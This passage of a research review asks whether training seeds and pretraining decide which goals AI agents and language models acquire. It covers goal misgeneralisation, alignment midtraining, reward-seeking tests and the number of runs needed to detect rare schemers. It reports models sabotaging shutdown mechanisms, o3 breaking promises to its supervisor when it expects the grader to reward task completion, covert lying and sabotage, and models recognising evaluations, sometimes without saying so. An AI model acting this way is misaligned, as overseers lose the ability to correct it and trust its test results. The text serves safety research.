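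None of the emergent misalignment studies described here repeated pretraining before fine-tuning on the bad data. Wang and colleagues used three seeds of GPT-4o for each result, but all three started with the characters produced by the same pretraining run. Their consistency is good evidence that bad advice reliably misaligns that base model, but weaker evidence about how a second GPT-4o, pretrained from scratch on the same text, would respond.

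## Can the seed alone decide which goal a trained agent pursues?

It is hard to tell from a language model's refusal rates and malicious answers what goal, if any, the model is pursuing. Goals are easier to study in small video-game agents. Researchers can train an agent on a game in which two goals call for the same moves, then change the game so that the goals call for different moves.

### The coin at the end of the level

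Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran the coin experiment that Hubinger describes. They used reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries out actions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The agent started at the left end of a level, had to avoid enemies and obstacles, and earned a reward of 10 only for reaching a coin. In all 100,000 training levels, the coin lay at the far right, next to a wall, so going for the coin and going to the end of the level earned the same reward.

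The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, generally ignoring the coin. They call this *goal misgeneralisation*, where an agent in an unfamiliar setting keeps its skills but uses them to pursue something other than what its training rewarded.

An agent that runs to the end of a level often touches the coin by accident. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%. The trained agent may simply have been better at dodging monsters and lava, so its success rate is little evidence that it was pursuing the coin.

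"Go to the end" was ambiguous too, because it could mean moving right or reaching the wall. When Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the end wall, it kept moving right in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall. But the agent's critic, a second component that estimates how much reward lies ahead, gave its highest estimate just before the wall, so that component had learned to value the wall. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses this experiment as its example of goal misgeneralisation and describes the agent as heading for the coin's original location, but the test with the passable wall fits "move right" better.

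A little extra data removed much of the ambiguity. Agents pursued the coin far more often when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that scattering the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere. But in a maze where Langosco and colleagues always put cheese in the top right corner, the agent learned to go to the corner. It kept using location as a guide until they spread the cheese over quite a large area during training.

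In the coin experiment, the seed did not decide the goal. Langosco and colleagues report that the behaviour was consistent across several seeds. The reward was consistent with at least two goals, reaching the coin and moving right, but the agent learned to move right each time, probably because that is easier to learn than recognising a coin.

### One hundred agents and a yellow line

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze. They then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those where the red line blocked the way, so it seemed to follow colour rather than shape.

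Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents to find the source of this preference. They first noticed a flaw in the original test. The game shrinks each picture from 512 pixels across to 64 before the agent receives it. This made the line vanish about half the time, so the agent could hardly choose it in those cases, while the gem vanished only about a fifth of the time.

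They therefore built simpler mazes, all five squares by five with no dead ends, in which both objects stayed visible and had pure colours. A test ended when the agent reached either object. Training one agent took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, which made it practical to repeat the training many times.

In the first experiment, the researchers trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line and changed only the seed, which set the starting weights and the selection of training mazes. They then tested all the agents on the same 1,000 new mazes. They measured skill by the number of steps an agent took to reach an object. Trained agents averaged 4 steps, and an agent moving at random averaged 96.

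The researchers measured preference by how often an agent reached one object before the other. Even an agent heading for the line sometimes steps on the other object first. This happened in about 20% of mazes when the other object was invisible, so they treated a score of 80% as a full preference.

Offered a red line and a yellow gem, most of the 100 agents strongly preferred the gem. Several had no preference, although they navigated just as well. The researchers then swapped the red line for a green one. Many of the same agents now went for the line, while others still went for the gem, and most kept their skills. Two agents from the same recipe could therefore find their way equally well and head for opposite objects, with only the seed to separate them. (Whether such a preference counts as a goal depends on criteria that the next section discusses.)

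### Why a green line is different from a red one

A picture reaches the agent as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue light. Yellow is a mixture of red and green. On a black background, the objects appear as follows:

| Object | Red grid | Green grid | Blue grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (the training object) | visible | visible | invisible |
| Red line | visible | invisible | invisible |
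| Green line | invisible | visible | invisible |
| Yellow gem | visible | visible | invisible |

During training, an agent earns the same reward whether it finds the yellow line using the red grid, the green grid or both. An agent that learns to look for a line in the green grid can't see a red line, so it goes to the gem. It goes to a green line instead of the gem, because that line looks just like the one from its training. An agent that relies on the red grid would do the reverse. Much of the apparent choice between colour and shape was therefore a choice between grids, which Ramanauskas and Şimşek describe as arbitrary.

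To check this, they trained 100 more agents with black backgrounds in place of the usual patterned ones, whose colours are spread unevenly across the three grids. Given a choice between a red line and a green line, roughly equal numbers of these agents preferred each. Many had no strong preference, which suggests that they used both grids. An agent's choice between the two lines accounted for 56% of the variation in its choice between the yellow gem and the red line.

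The rest of the variation has some other cause, and one result doesn't fit the explanation well. The researchers trained another 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background. Only the red grid shows that line, so they expected every agent to generalise in the same way. But when they offered a choice between a yellow line and a red gem, the agents again split roughly evenly. Both objects are visible in the red grid, so the choice of grid alone can't explain the split. Some agents may have responded more to the shape and others to the colour. Ramanauskas and Şimşek say they cannot explain the result.

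The two kinds of background help explain why the seed mattered here and not in the coin game. With patterned backgrounds, most agents did not choose the red line, but many chose the green one. With black backgrounds, red and green lines produced similar results. The seed seems to matter most when two solutions are about equally easy to learn. A change to the training recipe that makes one solution easier, such as a different set of backgrounds, can lead most runs to that solution.

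### One agent in 512

Some preferences turned up in only one or two runs. To look for more of them, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents, again changing only the seed, to reach a white line, which is visible in all three grids. They tested each agent on 11 pairs of objects, with 1,000 mazes per pair, and searched for unusual agents.

Agent 439 was the only one of the 512 that strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. Agent 410 very strongly preferred blue lines. Agent 2875 preferred purple lines, but it did worse than a random agent when both lines were visible in only one grid each. In a separate experiment with red lines, one agent learned to pursue a blue line capably when the alternative was a green line, even though blue lines never appeared in its training. The researchers could not explain why.

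Chance variation in the test mazes can't explain the strong preferences, because a preference measured over 1,000 mazes has a standard error of at most 1.6 percentage points. But the researchers had 22 measurements for each agent, and among 512 agents some will be extreme on at least one of them. They dismissed one agent's circular preferences among three colours as almost certainly a statistical accident. One case in 512 also gives only a rough idea of how common such an agent is.

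Ramanauskas and Şimşek show that chance can decide which of several objects a capable agent heads for, but how often this would happen in a richer environment is unknown. Real pictures rarely contain pure colours, and the researchers acknowledge that their maze may be too simple for agents to learn any meaningful generalisation.

### A motive learned before fine-tuning

A maze agent starts from random weights and learns only from the maze. A language model has already learned from a huge amount of text when developers begin fine-tuning it, and that text may make one goal more likely than another.

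Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested this with two motives that led to the same answers. *Midtraining* means training a base model on further documents before turning it into an assistant. The documents described an invented job, an AI dispatcher assigning crews to trading voyages. One set described dispatchers who follow a charter that lists which crews qualify and which of them take precedence, and never mentions money. Another set described dispatchers who maximise profit by hiring the cheapest crew. A control model was trained only on unrelated text.

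All the models then learned to follow instructions and went through fine-tuning on 8,192 examples of the job. In the ambiguous version, the charter and the profit motive always picked the same crew. One example has a voyage of difficulty 4 and five bidders, whose quotes add up as follows:

| Crew | Skill | Total quote, in coins |
|---|---|---|
| Kest | 5 | 405 |
| Uvara | 2 | 510 |
| Ilyan | 3 | 795 |
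| Jorra | 2 | 815 |
| Aldren | 3 | 890 |

The charter requires a crew's skill to be at least equal to the difficulty, so only Kest qualifies, and Kest is also the cheapest. If Kest had charged 200 coins more, the charter would still have required hiring Kest, but hiring Uvara would have been the most profitable choice. Baines and colleagues tested the finished models on cases like this, where the charter and profit favor different crews.

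The largest model, GLM-4.5-Air, has about 110 billion weights and was midtrained on 190 million tokens. Each entry in the table covers 3,000 of the model's decisions and gives the percentage that followed the charter, then the percentage that followed profit. The rest went to other crews or were unreadable.

| Midtraining documents | All examples ambiguous | 2% favour the charter | 2% favour profit |
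|---|---|---|---|
| Charter | 90 / 7 | 92 / 5 | 13 / 82 |
| Unrelated text | 37 / 55 | 77 / 9 | 5 / 92 |
| Profit | 5 / 92 | 38 / 46 | 0 / 62 |

When the fine-tuning examples were ambiguous, the documents a model had been trained on earlier determined which goal it pursued. After fine-tuning on identical examples, the model trained on documents about the charter followed it 90% of the time, and the model trained on documents about profit chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time.

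Replacing 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2%, with ones that contradicted the earlier documents undid much of this. The charter model's rate of following the charter fell from 90% to 13%, and the profit model's rate of choosing the cheapest crew fell from 92% to 46%. The full results support a reversed preference only in the charter model, although Baines and colleagues report one in both. The profit model still chose the cheapest crew more often than the charter's crew.

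Such a small share of the examples can have such a large effect because the ambiguous ones don't favor either motive, while the other 164 all favor the same one. The 2% of levels with randomly placed coins probably worked the same way. Five times as much midtraining barely helped. A charter model given a billion tokens still followed the charter only 17% of the time after training on the contrary examples. In conversation, the charter model trained on contrary examples still knew the charter and endorsed it about as readily as the one trained without them.

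The effect of the documents also depended on the model's size. They made no difference to the smallest model tested, which had 4 billion weights. In a model with 12 billion weights, the rate of following the charter after ambiguous fine-tuning rose from 18% with 1 million tokens of midtraining to 65% with 50 million.

### Rewards instead of examples

Fine-tuning on examples teaches a model to copy correct answers. Baines and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, in which the model chose a crew itself, still in ambiguous cases, and earned a reward when it was right. They used a different model for this, Gemma 4 with 26 billion weights. As a shortcut, they trained its base version on the documents and added the resulting weight changes to the public assistant version.

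When the models answered without writing out their reasoning, the earlier documents had little effect. The charter model followed the charter only 8 percentage points more often than the control, and both came to prefer the cheapest crew. Baines and colleagues report that the same gap was 34 points after fine-tuning on examples, though their table of full results implies about 20.

When the model did write out its reasoning, the charter documents gave it a moderate advantage before reinforcement learning, and that advantage shrank slightly afterwards. The charter model often used the charter to narrow down the crews, sometimes quoting phrases it had seen only in midtraining, and then chose the cheapest crew anyway. The researchers could not tell whether it had failed to remember some of the rules or was ignoring them.

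The models therefore kept the knowledge from midtraining, but its influence on the choice depended on the training method. The documents influenced the choice much less in the models trained by reinforcement learning, which are the closer comparison to the maze agents because those also learned by reinforcement learning.

### What happens when only the fine-tuning seed changes?

Baines and colleagues varied the documents used to train a model before fine-tuning, not the seed. They did only one training run for most combinations of model and data. Their results show that this earlier data can determine which of two motives a model acquires, but not how much the outcome would vary by chance.

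The control models give a rough idea of how much results vary by chance. Baines and colleagues trained four versions of a model with 27 billion weights on different amounts of unrelated text and then on the same ambiguous examples. These versions followed the charter in 40%, 32%, 26% and 43% of test cases, in order of increasing text. The share neither rises nor falls steadily, so part of this 17-point range is probably chance. If so, small effects of midtraining are hard to trust, such as the 8- and 14-point increases from charter documents at the two smallest amounts of text. The gap between 90% and 5% in the largest model is far too wide for such chance variation to explain.

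In an appendix, Baines and colleagues repeat the ambiguous fine-tuning several times with different seeds, using a 12-billion-weight model midtrained on 16 million tokens of charter documents. They chart the results but don't give a number for the spread. With a similar amount of midtraining, 19 million tokens, the same type of model followed the charter in 49% of choices and profit in 43%. If the maze results are a guide, chance should matter most when the balance is this even.

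No study published in 2026 appears to have repeated fine-tuning with two competing motives across many seeds, though a small or recent one could easily have been missed. In the closest study, Yang and Park looked at small transformers that learned the positions of cities, and fine-tuned seven pretrained models with 14 seeds each. Models from good pretraining runs scored at least 31% on mixed groups of cities, and those from bad runs scored at most 10%. The fine-tuning seed could decide success or failure only for models near the boundary between the two. In a larger repetition, with 43 pretraining runs and ten fine-tuning seeds each, the pretraining run accounted for 73.6% of the variation.

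That study measured whether a skill carries over to new cases, not which goal a model pursues, but its results suggest the same conclusion as the experiment with the dispatchers. A small agent that starts from random weights has no built-in preference for a red grid over a green one, so chance can decide what the data leave open. A pretrained model already has leanings when fine-tuning begins, and these largely decide it instead.

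Those leanings may not come from the text alone. Chang and colleagues found that pretraining again on the same text changed which requests a model refused, so the seed could influence a model's motives through pretraining. Baines and colleagues could not have detected such an effect, because they started each type of model from one pretrained checkpoint.

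## When does a difference in behaviour show a difference in goals?

Suppose two runs of one recipe produce two AI dispatchers like those that Baines and colleagues trained. A voyage comes up for which the charter requires one crew, but another crew is cheaper. One dispatcher hires the charter's crew and the other hires the cheaper one. It is tempting to conclude that they have different goals, but the conclusion depends on five claims:

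1. The two models give conflicting answers.
2. The difference is stable when researchers ask again.
3. It comes from what each model favours, and not from what each can do.
4. It holds across situations that look quite different.
5. It guides plans, so that each model will accept a cost now to get more of what it favours later.

### How each claim can fail

Two answers can differ in wording without conflicting. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, call two answers incompatible if no single agent could sincerely endorse both. Two dispatchers' answers are incompatible if they hire different crews for the same voyage, but not if they hire the same crew and only one complains about the price.

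Conflicting answers can also be sampling noise. If both dispatchers hire the charter's crew half the time, single answers from each will conflict in half of comparisons, even though the models behave identically. Asking each model 100 times helps show whether they differ. If one then hired the charter's crew 60 times and the other 40, the gap would be about 2.9 standard errors, which would rarely happen by chance.

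A stable difference in behaviour may still come from a difference in skill. The dispatcher that hires the more expensive crew may favour the charter, or it may be bad at adding up quotes. Researchers can check by telling it to hire the cheapest crew. If it still picks the expensive one, at least part of the difference comes from skill.

A difference in thresholds can look like a difference in goals too. Suppose two models rate the harm of three requests at 3, 5 and 7 out of 10. One refuses anything above 4 and the other anything above 6, so the first refuses two requests and the second refuses one. The second model is less cautious, but both agree about which requests are worse. Correlations like the ones Chang and colleagues calculated can help to distinguish a difference in thresholds from a difference in goals.

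A model may also have no preference between the options. Graham and colleagues discuss an experiment in which language models had to choose between saving people from different countries. When other researchers added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison, so some of its earlier choices may have reflected indifference. Models from two training runs could both be indifferent and still tend to choose different countries because of a trivial association with a country's name.

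A shallow cue can cause a stable difference in behaviour that is unrelated to skill. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, cite a pneumonia classifier that learned to recognise which hospital had taken an X-ray. A classifier from another run might have learned to look at the lungs, but neither would be pursuing a goal. Similarly, a dispatcher that always hires the most skilled crew might seem to follow the charter. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to test it on voyages for which the charter requires a different crew.

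Behaviour that looks like a general drive, such as self-preservation, can also depend on the details of one situation. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026) reports more than 100,000 trials on 13 models, several of which sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in order to finish a simple task. How often they did so depended on how clearly the prompt told them to allow the shutdown and where in the prompt that instruction appeared. According to Graham and colleagues, a later analysis found that the resistance largely disappeared once the prompt made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority. The models may have been resolving an ambiguous instruction in different ways.

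Plans are the hardest to test. Suppose the cheapest crew will double its price after today, and the dispatcher will need a crew every week. A model whose goal is profit should pay more now to avoid the increase, while a model that has only learned to pick the lowest number will not. But planning within one task doesn't show that a model has a goal beyond that task. *Context-dependent consequentialism*, an online discussion of goals in AI, considers whether a system could carry out a six-month research project, revising its plans as it goes, without having a goal it would sacrifice anything else to achieve.

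Ramanauskas and Şimşek's maze agents, which differed only in seed, pass the tests of stability and skill. But the mazes were all small and of one kind, so the experiment gives little evidence about other situations and almost none about plans. "Preference" is therefore a safer word than "goal" for what the seed determined.

### One model that gives many answers

When a recipe produces bad behaviour in 10% of answers, the seed may have nothing to do with it. Each run might misbehave in 10% of its conversations, or one run in ten might misbehave in all of them. Let $p_s$ be the probability that the model from seed $s$ misbehaves in a conversation, and let $X$ be 1 if a randomly chosen conversation with a randomly chosen run goes badly and 0 otherwise. As with refusal rates, the variance splits into two parts:

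$$\operatorname{Var}(X) = \operatorname{Var}_s(p_s) + \mathbb{E}_s\big[p_s(1-p_s)\big].$$

The total variance in behaviour is the variance between runs plus the variance between samples from the same run. If every run misbehaves 10% of the time, all the variance is between samples. If one run in ten always misbehaves and the rest never do, all the variance is between runs. The total is 0.09 in both cases, and asking each of 100 runs one question would give about ten bad answers either way. Asking each run 20 times would separate the two cases, because in the second case the bad runs would give 20 bad answers each and the others none.

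Taking more samples from one run does not make up for having few runs. *Why2Speak* (2026) reports a reinforcement-learning experiment with two reward schemes and three seeds for each. The measured effect was statistically significant within every run, but under one scheme it was +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110 across the three seeds, so its sign depended on the seed. A researcher with only the second run could have collected more samples and become more confident in the wrong conclusion about the reward scheme.

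Graham and colleagues measured how much models contradict themselves. They wrote 175 short questions that were meant to leave no room for ambiguity or indifference, such as whether it is fine to drive home after four beers. They put each question to each model 20 times, and another model sorted the answers into groups that were compatible with each other. If $p_k$ is the share of answers in group $k$, the spread is the entropy

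$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k,$$

and $e^H$ is roughly the number of positions the model holds. If 20 answers split evenly into two groups, $H$ is 0.69 and the model holds two positions. If 19 agree and one does not, $H$ is 0.20 and the number is about 1.2.

Sixteen ordinary models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged 0.06. A copy of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on insecure code, the standard example of emergent misalignment, scored 0.89, or about 2.4 positions per question. It gave five incompatible identities when asked 20 times to describe itself. When asked whether it had goals its developers did not intend, it answered in one case that it sought power and in another that it wanted to make the world a better place. Another model, fine-tuned on biographical facts that matched Adolf Hitler's, was reported to have taken on his persona. But it was as likely to answer "Hitler" when a user asked "Who am I?"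 as when the user asked who it was.

This bears on the emergent misalignment results from earlier sections. If two models fine-tuned with different seeds give misaligned answers 10% and 20% of the time, and each contradicts itself from one answer to the next, then the seed has changed how often misaligned answers appear, but it is hard to say which goal it has changed.

The evidence has limits. The insecure-code model also lost 16 points on a test of school maths, so some of its contradictions may come from lost ability, though most of the other fine-tuned models lost no points and were still less consistent than ordinary models. Graham and colleagues also acknowledge that the questions they count as clear-cut resemble those developers train assistants to answer, which may favour the ordinary models. In one pair of fine-tuned models, mixing in an equal amount of harmless data restored consistency,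 so fine-tuning does not always make a model contradict itself.

Inconsistency doesn't rule out scheming either. Some participants in online discussions have suggested that a model might scheme in some conversations and not in others. *The Pando Problem*, an essay on what counts as an individual AI, distinguishes the character in one conversation from the whole trained model behind all of them. Carlsmith's schemer is a model, but a real model might not have the same aim in every conversation. If a few copies of a model tried to gain power while many equally capable copies tried to help, developers could perhaps use the helpful ones to catch the others. They could not do that if one unlucky seed had made every copy a schemer.

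### Changing what a model believes about its grader

In most tests, researchers observe what a model does in a situation and guess at its motive. To detect *reward-seeking*, Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, developed a method that changes the model's beliefs and measures how its behaviour changes. They define reward-seeking as acting on beliefs about what the *grader* rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores a model's answers, usually in training. As long as the grader rewards what developers want, a reward-seeker and a model that shares the developers' aims behave the same way.

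To separate them, the researchers make two copies of the model and fine-tune each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. For one copy, the documents describe a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and an OpenAI leadership that insists on honesty. For the other, the documents swap these preferences. The documents never show an AI acting on the preferences, so neither copy can imitate one. Both copies then take the same test.

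The documents have to give two parties conflicting preferences. In early attempts, the researchers changed only one party's preference, and the models guessed that the others would agree. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that EU law favoured a certain coding style and concluded that the leadership must want it too.

One test asks the model to write a program with a tool that it may use only after promising its supervisor not to use it. The researchers counted how often it made the promise and then broke it:

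| Model | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3, early in reinforcement learning | 40% | 24% |
| The same model, late in reinforcement learning | 87% | 9% |

Both versions come from a training run that aimed only at ability, without safety training. For most of their tests, the researchers compare the two copies by log-odds, because a rate that is already near 0% or 100% has little room to move. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the rates in a row of the table, the gap is

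$$\Delta = \ln\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \ln\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}.$$

This gives about 0.7 for the early version and 4.2 for the late one. The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it expected the grader to reward.

In tests of coding style, the gap grew over training only when the documents involved the grader. It changed much less when they set users against OpenAI's leadership, or either of them against EU law. This is evidence against the possibility that later versions simply absorb the documents better. The researchers also tried the method on three models they had trained to please users, the grader and the leadership respectively. On short programming tasks, it identified the right party each time. On three other tests, the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader, which the researchers attribute to incomplete training.

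To find out how stable the measurement is, Højmark and colleagues repeated one fine-tune five times on a smaller open model, with a new selection of documents each time, and counted how often each copy used a particular coding style. The rates ranged from 82% to 88% partway through fine-tuning and from 82% to 86% at the end. Each rate came from 200 to 245 answers. With samples of that size, five copies with the same underlying rate would typically show a spread of about 6 points by chance, so the experiment found no clear sign that the fine-tunes differed.

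That result is reassuring for the method, but limited. Any two of the five document sets shared 81–84% of their documents, so the researchers regard the spread as a lower bound. They also used an earlier version of the procedure and repeated only one side of a comparison. Most importantly, they repeated the fine-tuning used for measurement, not the reinforcement learning that produced the model's motives. The o3 results come from a single training run, and another seed might have produced a model that cared less about the grader.

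The method would suit a seed study. Researchers could train ten models with one recipe, calculate $\Delta$ for each, and compare the spread across models with the spread from measuring one model ten times. Even then, a large $\Delta$ would not identify a schemer, because Højmark and colleagues' definition of reward-seeking covers both models that may want approval for its own sake and models that may seek it to avoid being modified.

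### Equal scores and different goals

Runs that behave alike may still have different goals, especially if some of them are schemers. Bayes' rule gives a way to see how little good scores can establish:

$$\frac{P(\text{schemer}\mid\text{pass})}{P(\text{honest}\mid\text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{schemer})}{P(\text{honest})}\times\frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{schemer})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{honest})}.$$

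Suppose a developer thinks there is a 25% chance that a model is a schemer, and a schemer would pass a safety test 95% as often as an honest model. A pass lowers that chance to about 24%. More tests of the same kind add little, because a schemer that recognises one as a test will probably recognise the rest.

Models already reason about tests in this way. Højmark and colleagues tried stating the grader's preference openly in the prompt, and some models treated the conflict as a trap. One reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. Its answer was the same as an honest model's, but its reason was not. The researchers taught beliefs through documents partly to avoid this problem, though they doubt the method will keep working if future models notice that someone has altered their beliefs. (How many runs it would take to find a rare schemer is a separate question,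 which the next section takes up.)

### Is there a goal behind the behaviour?

Some researchers reject the idea that an AI can have a goal its behaviour doesn't reveal. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, an essay Nora Belrose co-wrote, argues that talk of goals is only a way of categorising patterns of behaviour. On this view, training gives an AI a collection of habits that different situations trigger, and people may or may not find it useful to describe those habits as a goal.

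The essay illustrates this with a puzzle from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. A frog snaps at flies, but most small black dots in its natural surroundings are flies, so snapping at black dots would feed it just as well. Fodor thought natural selection could not settle which of the two the frog was aiming at, and took this as an objection to the theory. The essay answers that the frog has no precise aim to settle. The same would apply to Carlsmith's gold coins and round gold things. On this view, if two runs would act alike in every situation, the question of which one "really" wants coins has no answer, and suspecting a hidden motive is "unfalsifiable speculation".

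Finding an objective inside the network would not necessarily help. The essay imagines a hospital system in which a language model proposes many operation plans and a classifier picks the one least likely to lead to a lawsuit. One could call avoiding lawsuits the system's inner goal. But the essay argues that if the system searched through ever more plans, it would find ones the classifier wrongly rates as low-risk, such as having staff clean the operating room forever, and would not start blackmailing the hospital's managers.

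The main reply is that a schemer's goal would change its behaviour when it had a real chance to gain power, even if no such chance came up in training. The essay describes the task of training as producing systems that behave well in the scenarios they are likely to encounter, but a deployed model may encounter scenarios that its training never included. The essay itself lists behaviour in unfamiliar situations as a major open question.

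Describing a system's goals can also help predict its behaviour, even if goals are only summaries of behaviour. Someone who describes a chess program as trying to win can predict its moves in positions it has never faced, which they could not do from a list of its past moves. In the o3 results, the claim that the model does what it thinks the grader rewards is likewise a claim about behaviour, and researchers tested it by changing what the model thought the grader rewarded.

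The two sides therefore disagree less about seed studies than it might seem. Both can accept that a difference between two runs matters if the resulting models would act differently under some condition that could arise. The dispute over goals is also separate from the essay's main objection to the counting argument. Belrose has described the section on goals as a fallback for readers who still accept counting arguments.

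### What a seed study would have to measure

To bear on goals, a study that trains one recipe with many seeds would need to measure:

- how much answers vary between runs compared with repeated answers from each run
- whether each run can carry out the option it does not choose when researchers tell it to
- what each run does when the candidate goals call for different actions, across several kinds of task and wording
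- whether each run will accept a cost now for more of what it seems to favour later
- how each run's behaviour changes with its beliefs about what the grader rewards and whether anyone is checking, with repeated measurements of a single run for comparison

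## How many runs would it take to find a rare schemer?

Even a perfect test of a model's goals can only detect the schemers that training has produced. If one seed in a hundred produces a schemer, a study of five seeds will probably contain none.

### The chance of missing a rare outcome

Suppose a recipe yields a schemer with probability $p$, and the runs are independent, so the result of one run doesn't change the chances for the next. All $n$ runs turn out not to be schemers with probability $(1-p)^n$, so the chance of getting at least one schemer is

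$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

With $p$ at 1% and five runs, this is 4.9%.

Researchers usually face the reverse problem. They have trained $n$ runs, found no schemer, and want to know how large $p$ could still be. The standard approach is to rule out any value of $p$ that would give such a clean result less than 5% of the time. The largest value that remains solves $(1-p)^n = 0.05$, which gives

$$p_{\max} = 1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

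| Runs | Chance of at least one schemer if $p$ is 1% | Largest $p$ still plausible if no run is a schemer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.0% | 63% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 45% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 26% |
| 100 | 63% | 3.0% |
| 299 | 95% | 1.0% |

If three training runs produce no schemers, the 95% upper limit on the rate of schemers is still above one half. Beyond about 30 such runs, the limit is close to $3/n$, where $n$ is the number of runs, so halving it takes twice as many runs. Ruling out a rate of 1% at the same confidence level takes 299 runs without a schemer.

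Small studies can miss outcomes that aren't rare. Two of van der Wal and colleagues' ten largest models were outliers. A team that had trained only three of those ten, chosen at random, would have had a 47% chance of missing both.

### Tests that miss some schemers

These figures assume that researchers recognise every schemer they train. If their tests catch a schemer with probability $s$, then each run produces a schemer *and* exposes it with probability $p \times s$, and the chance of catching at least one becomes

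$$1-(1-ps)^n.$$

The limit on $p$ after $n$ clean runs rises to $(1-0.05^{1/n})/s$. If tests catch one schemer in five, so that $s = 0.2$, then 100 clean runs only show that $p$ is below about 15%. Showing that $p$ is below 1% takes 1,497 clean runs. With 13 or fewer runs, the limit is above 100%, so a clean result doesn't rule out any value of $p$.

The 0.2 is only an illustration, since nobody knows the real value of $s$. There is good evidence that models can recognise tests, which would help a schemer pass them. In Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), a joint project with OpenAI, researchers trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini not to take covert actions such as lying or sabotaging work. Across 26 tests, the rate of these actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini.

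Over the same training, the share of answers that reasoned openly about being tested rose from 2.3% to 4.5% for o3 and from 0.9% to 5.5% for o4-mini. In a separate training run aimed only at ability, it rose from 2.0% to 20.6%. The researchers intervened on o3's reasoning and found that thinking about being tested made covert actions less likely, so some of the improvement may have come from models noticing the tests. But the models often guessed the purpose of a test wrongly, and sometimes misbehaved after guessing it correctly. Apollo Research found no sign that they were pursuing long-term goals of their own, so the experiment does not show how often a real schemer would go undetected.

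The problem has continued with newer models. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reports that in roughly 9% of transcripts from one alignment evaluation, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned that it might be in a test. According to Anthropic's report on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, quoted in the online post *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, Apollo Research found no severe misalignment in preliminary tests. But the model talked about being tested so often that Apollo did not expect to learn much about its alignment.

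Counting these remarks probably understates how often models recognise a test. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its Mythos 5 model did not always put such awareness into words. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) compared what six open models wrote with their internal activity. Depending on the model, 94% to 99.8% of answers to an honesty test contained no sign that the model thought it was being tested. Yet in every model, a simple classifier that read the activity of one layer, the one where it worked best, ranked a random test question as more test-like than a random message from a real user over 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The classifier may have partly picked up differences in topic and style between the test questions and the messages.

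Asking models directly gives similar results. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) had 12 models judge whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. The four open models scored 0.78 to 0.81 on the same measure, and leading commercial models also scored well above chance. The UK's AI Security Institute made its simulated workplaces realistic enough that models could no longer reliably tell them from real use. But when prompted, the models could still distinguish alignment tests from harmless real-world data, because the tasks were recognisable.

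Better methods could raise $s$. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) suggests building a distribution of inputs broad enough to give some probability to anything a model might meet in use, then estimating how likely the model is to do something catastrophic on inputs drawn from it. This could expose rare behaviour in an existing model, but finding rare models would still require training more models.

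Tests can also flag honest models. If 1% of honest runs fail a test, 299 honest runs would produce about three false alarms, and researchers would have to investigate each one.

### Why ten fine-tunes can count as one run

The formulas also assume that runs are independent. Runs that share a base model may not be, because they all carry the same random effects from its pretraining.

Suppose one pretraining run in ten produces a base model that always becomes a schemer after post-training, and the other nine produce models that never do. A team pretrains one model, post-trains ten copies with different seeds, tests them perfectly and finds no schemer. If the team treated the copies as ten independent runs, it would conclude that schemers make up at most 26% of outcomes. But the copies share a base model, so they all had to turn out the same way. The team has learned about only one pretraining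 run, and one run without a schemer leaves any rate up to 95% plausible.

In a less extreme case, post-training matters too. Let $q$ be the share of pretraining runs that produce a risky base model, and $r$ the probability that post-training turns a risky one into a schemer. If a team post-trains $k$ copies of each of $m$ base models, the chance that at least one copy is a schemer is

$$1-\Big[1-q\big(1-(1-r)^k\big)\Big]^m.$$

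If $q$ is 10% and $r$ is 50%, 5% of finished models are schemers. The table compares this case with one where post-training turns 5% of copies into schemers regardless of the base model. Each design produces ten finished models.

| Design | Only some base models are risky | All base models are equally risky |
|---|---|---|
| Ten base models, one copy of each | 40% | 40% |
| Five base models, two copies of each | 32% | 40% |
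| One base model, ten copies | 10% | 40% |

Each percentage is the chance of getting at least one schemer. If all the relevant randomness enters during post-training, the cheapest design is as likely to find a schemer as the most expensive one. If much of it enters during pretraining, the cheapest design is only a quarter as likely to find one.

Nobody has measured which case applies to scheming. Pretraining strongly affects which harmful requests a model refuses. Chang and colleagues matched all 75 of their test models to the right pretraining run by comparing only which requests the models refused.

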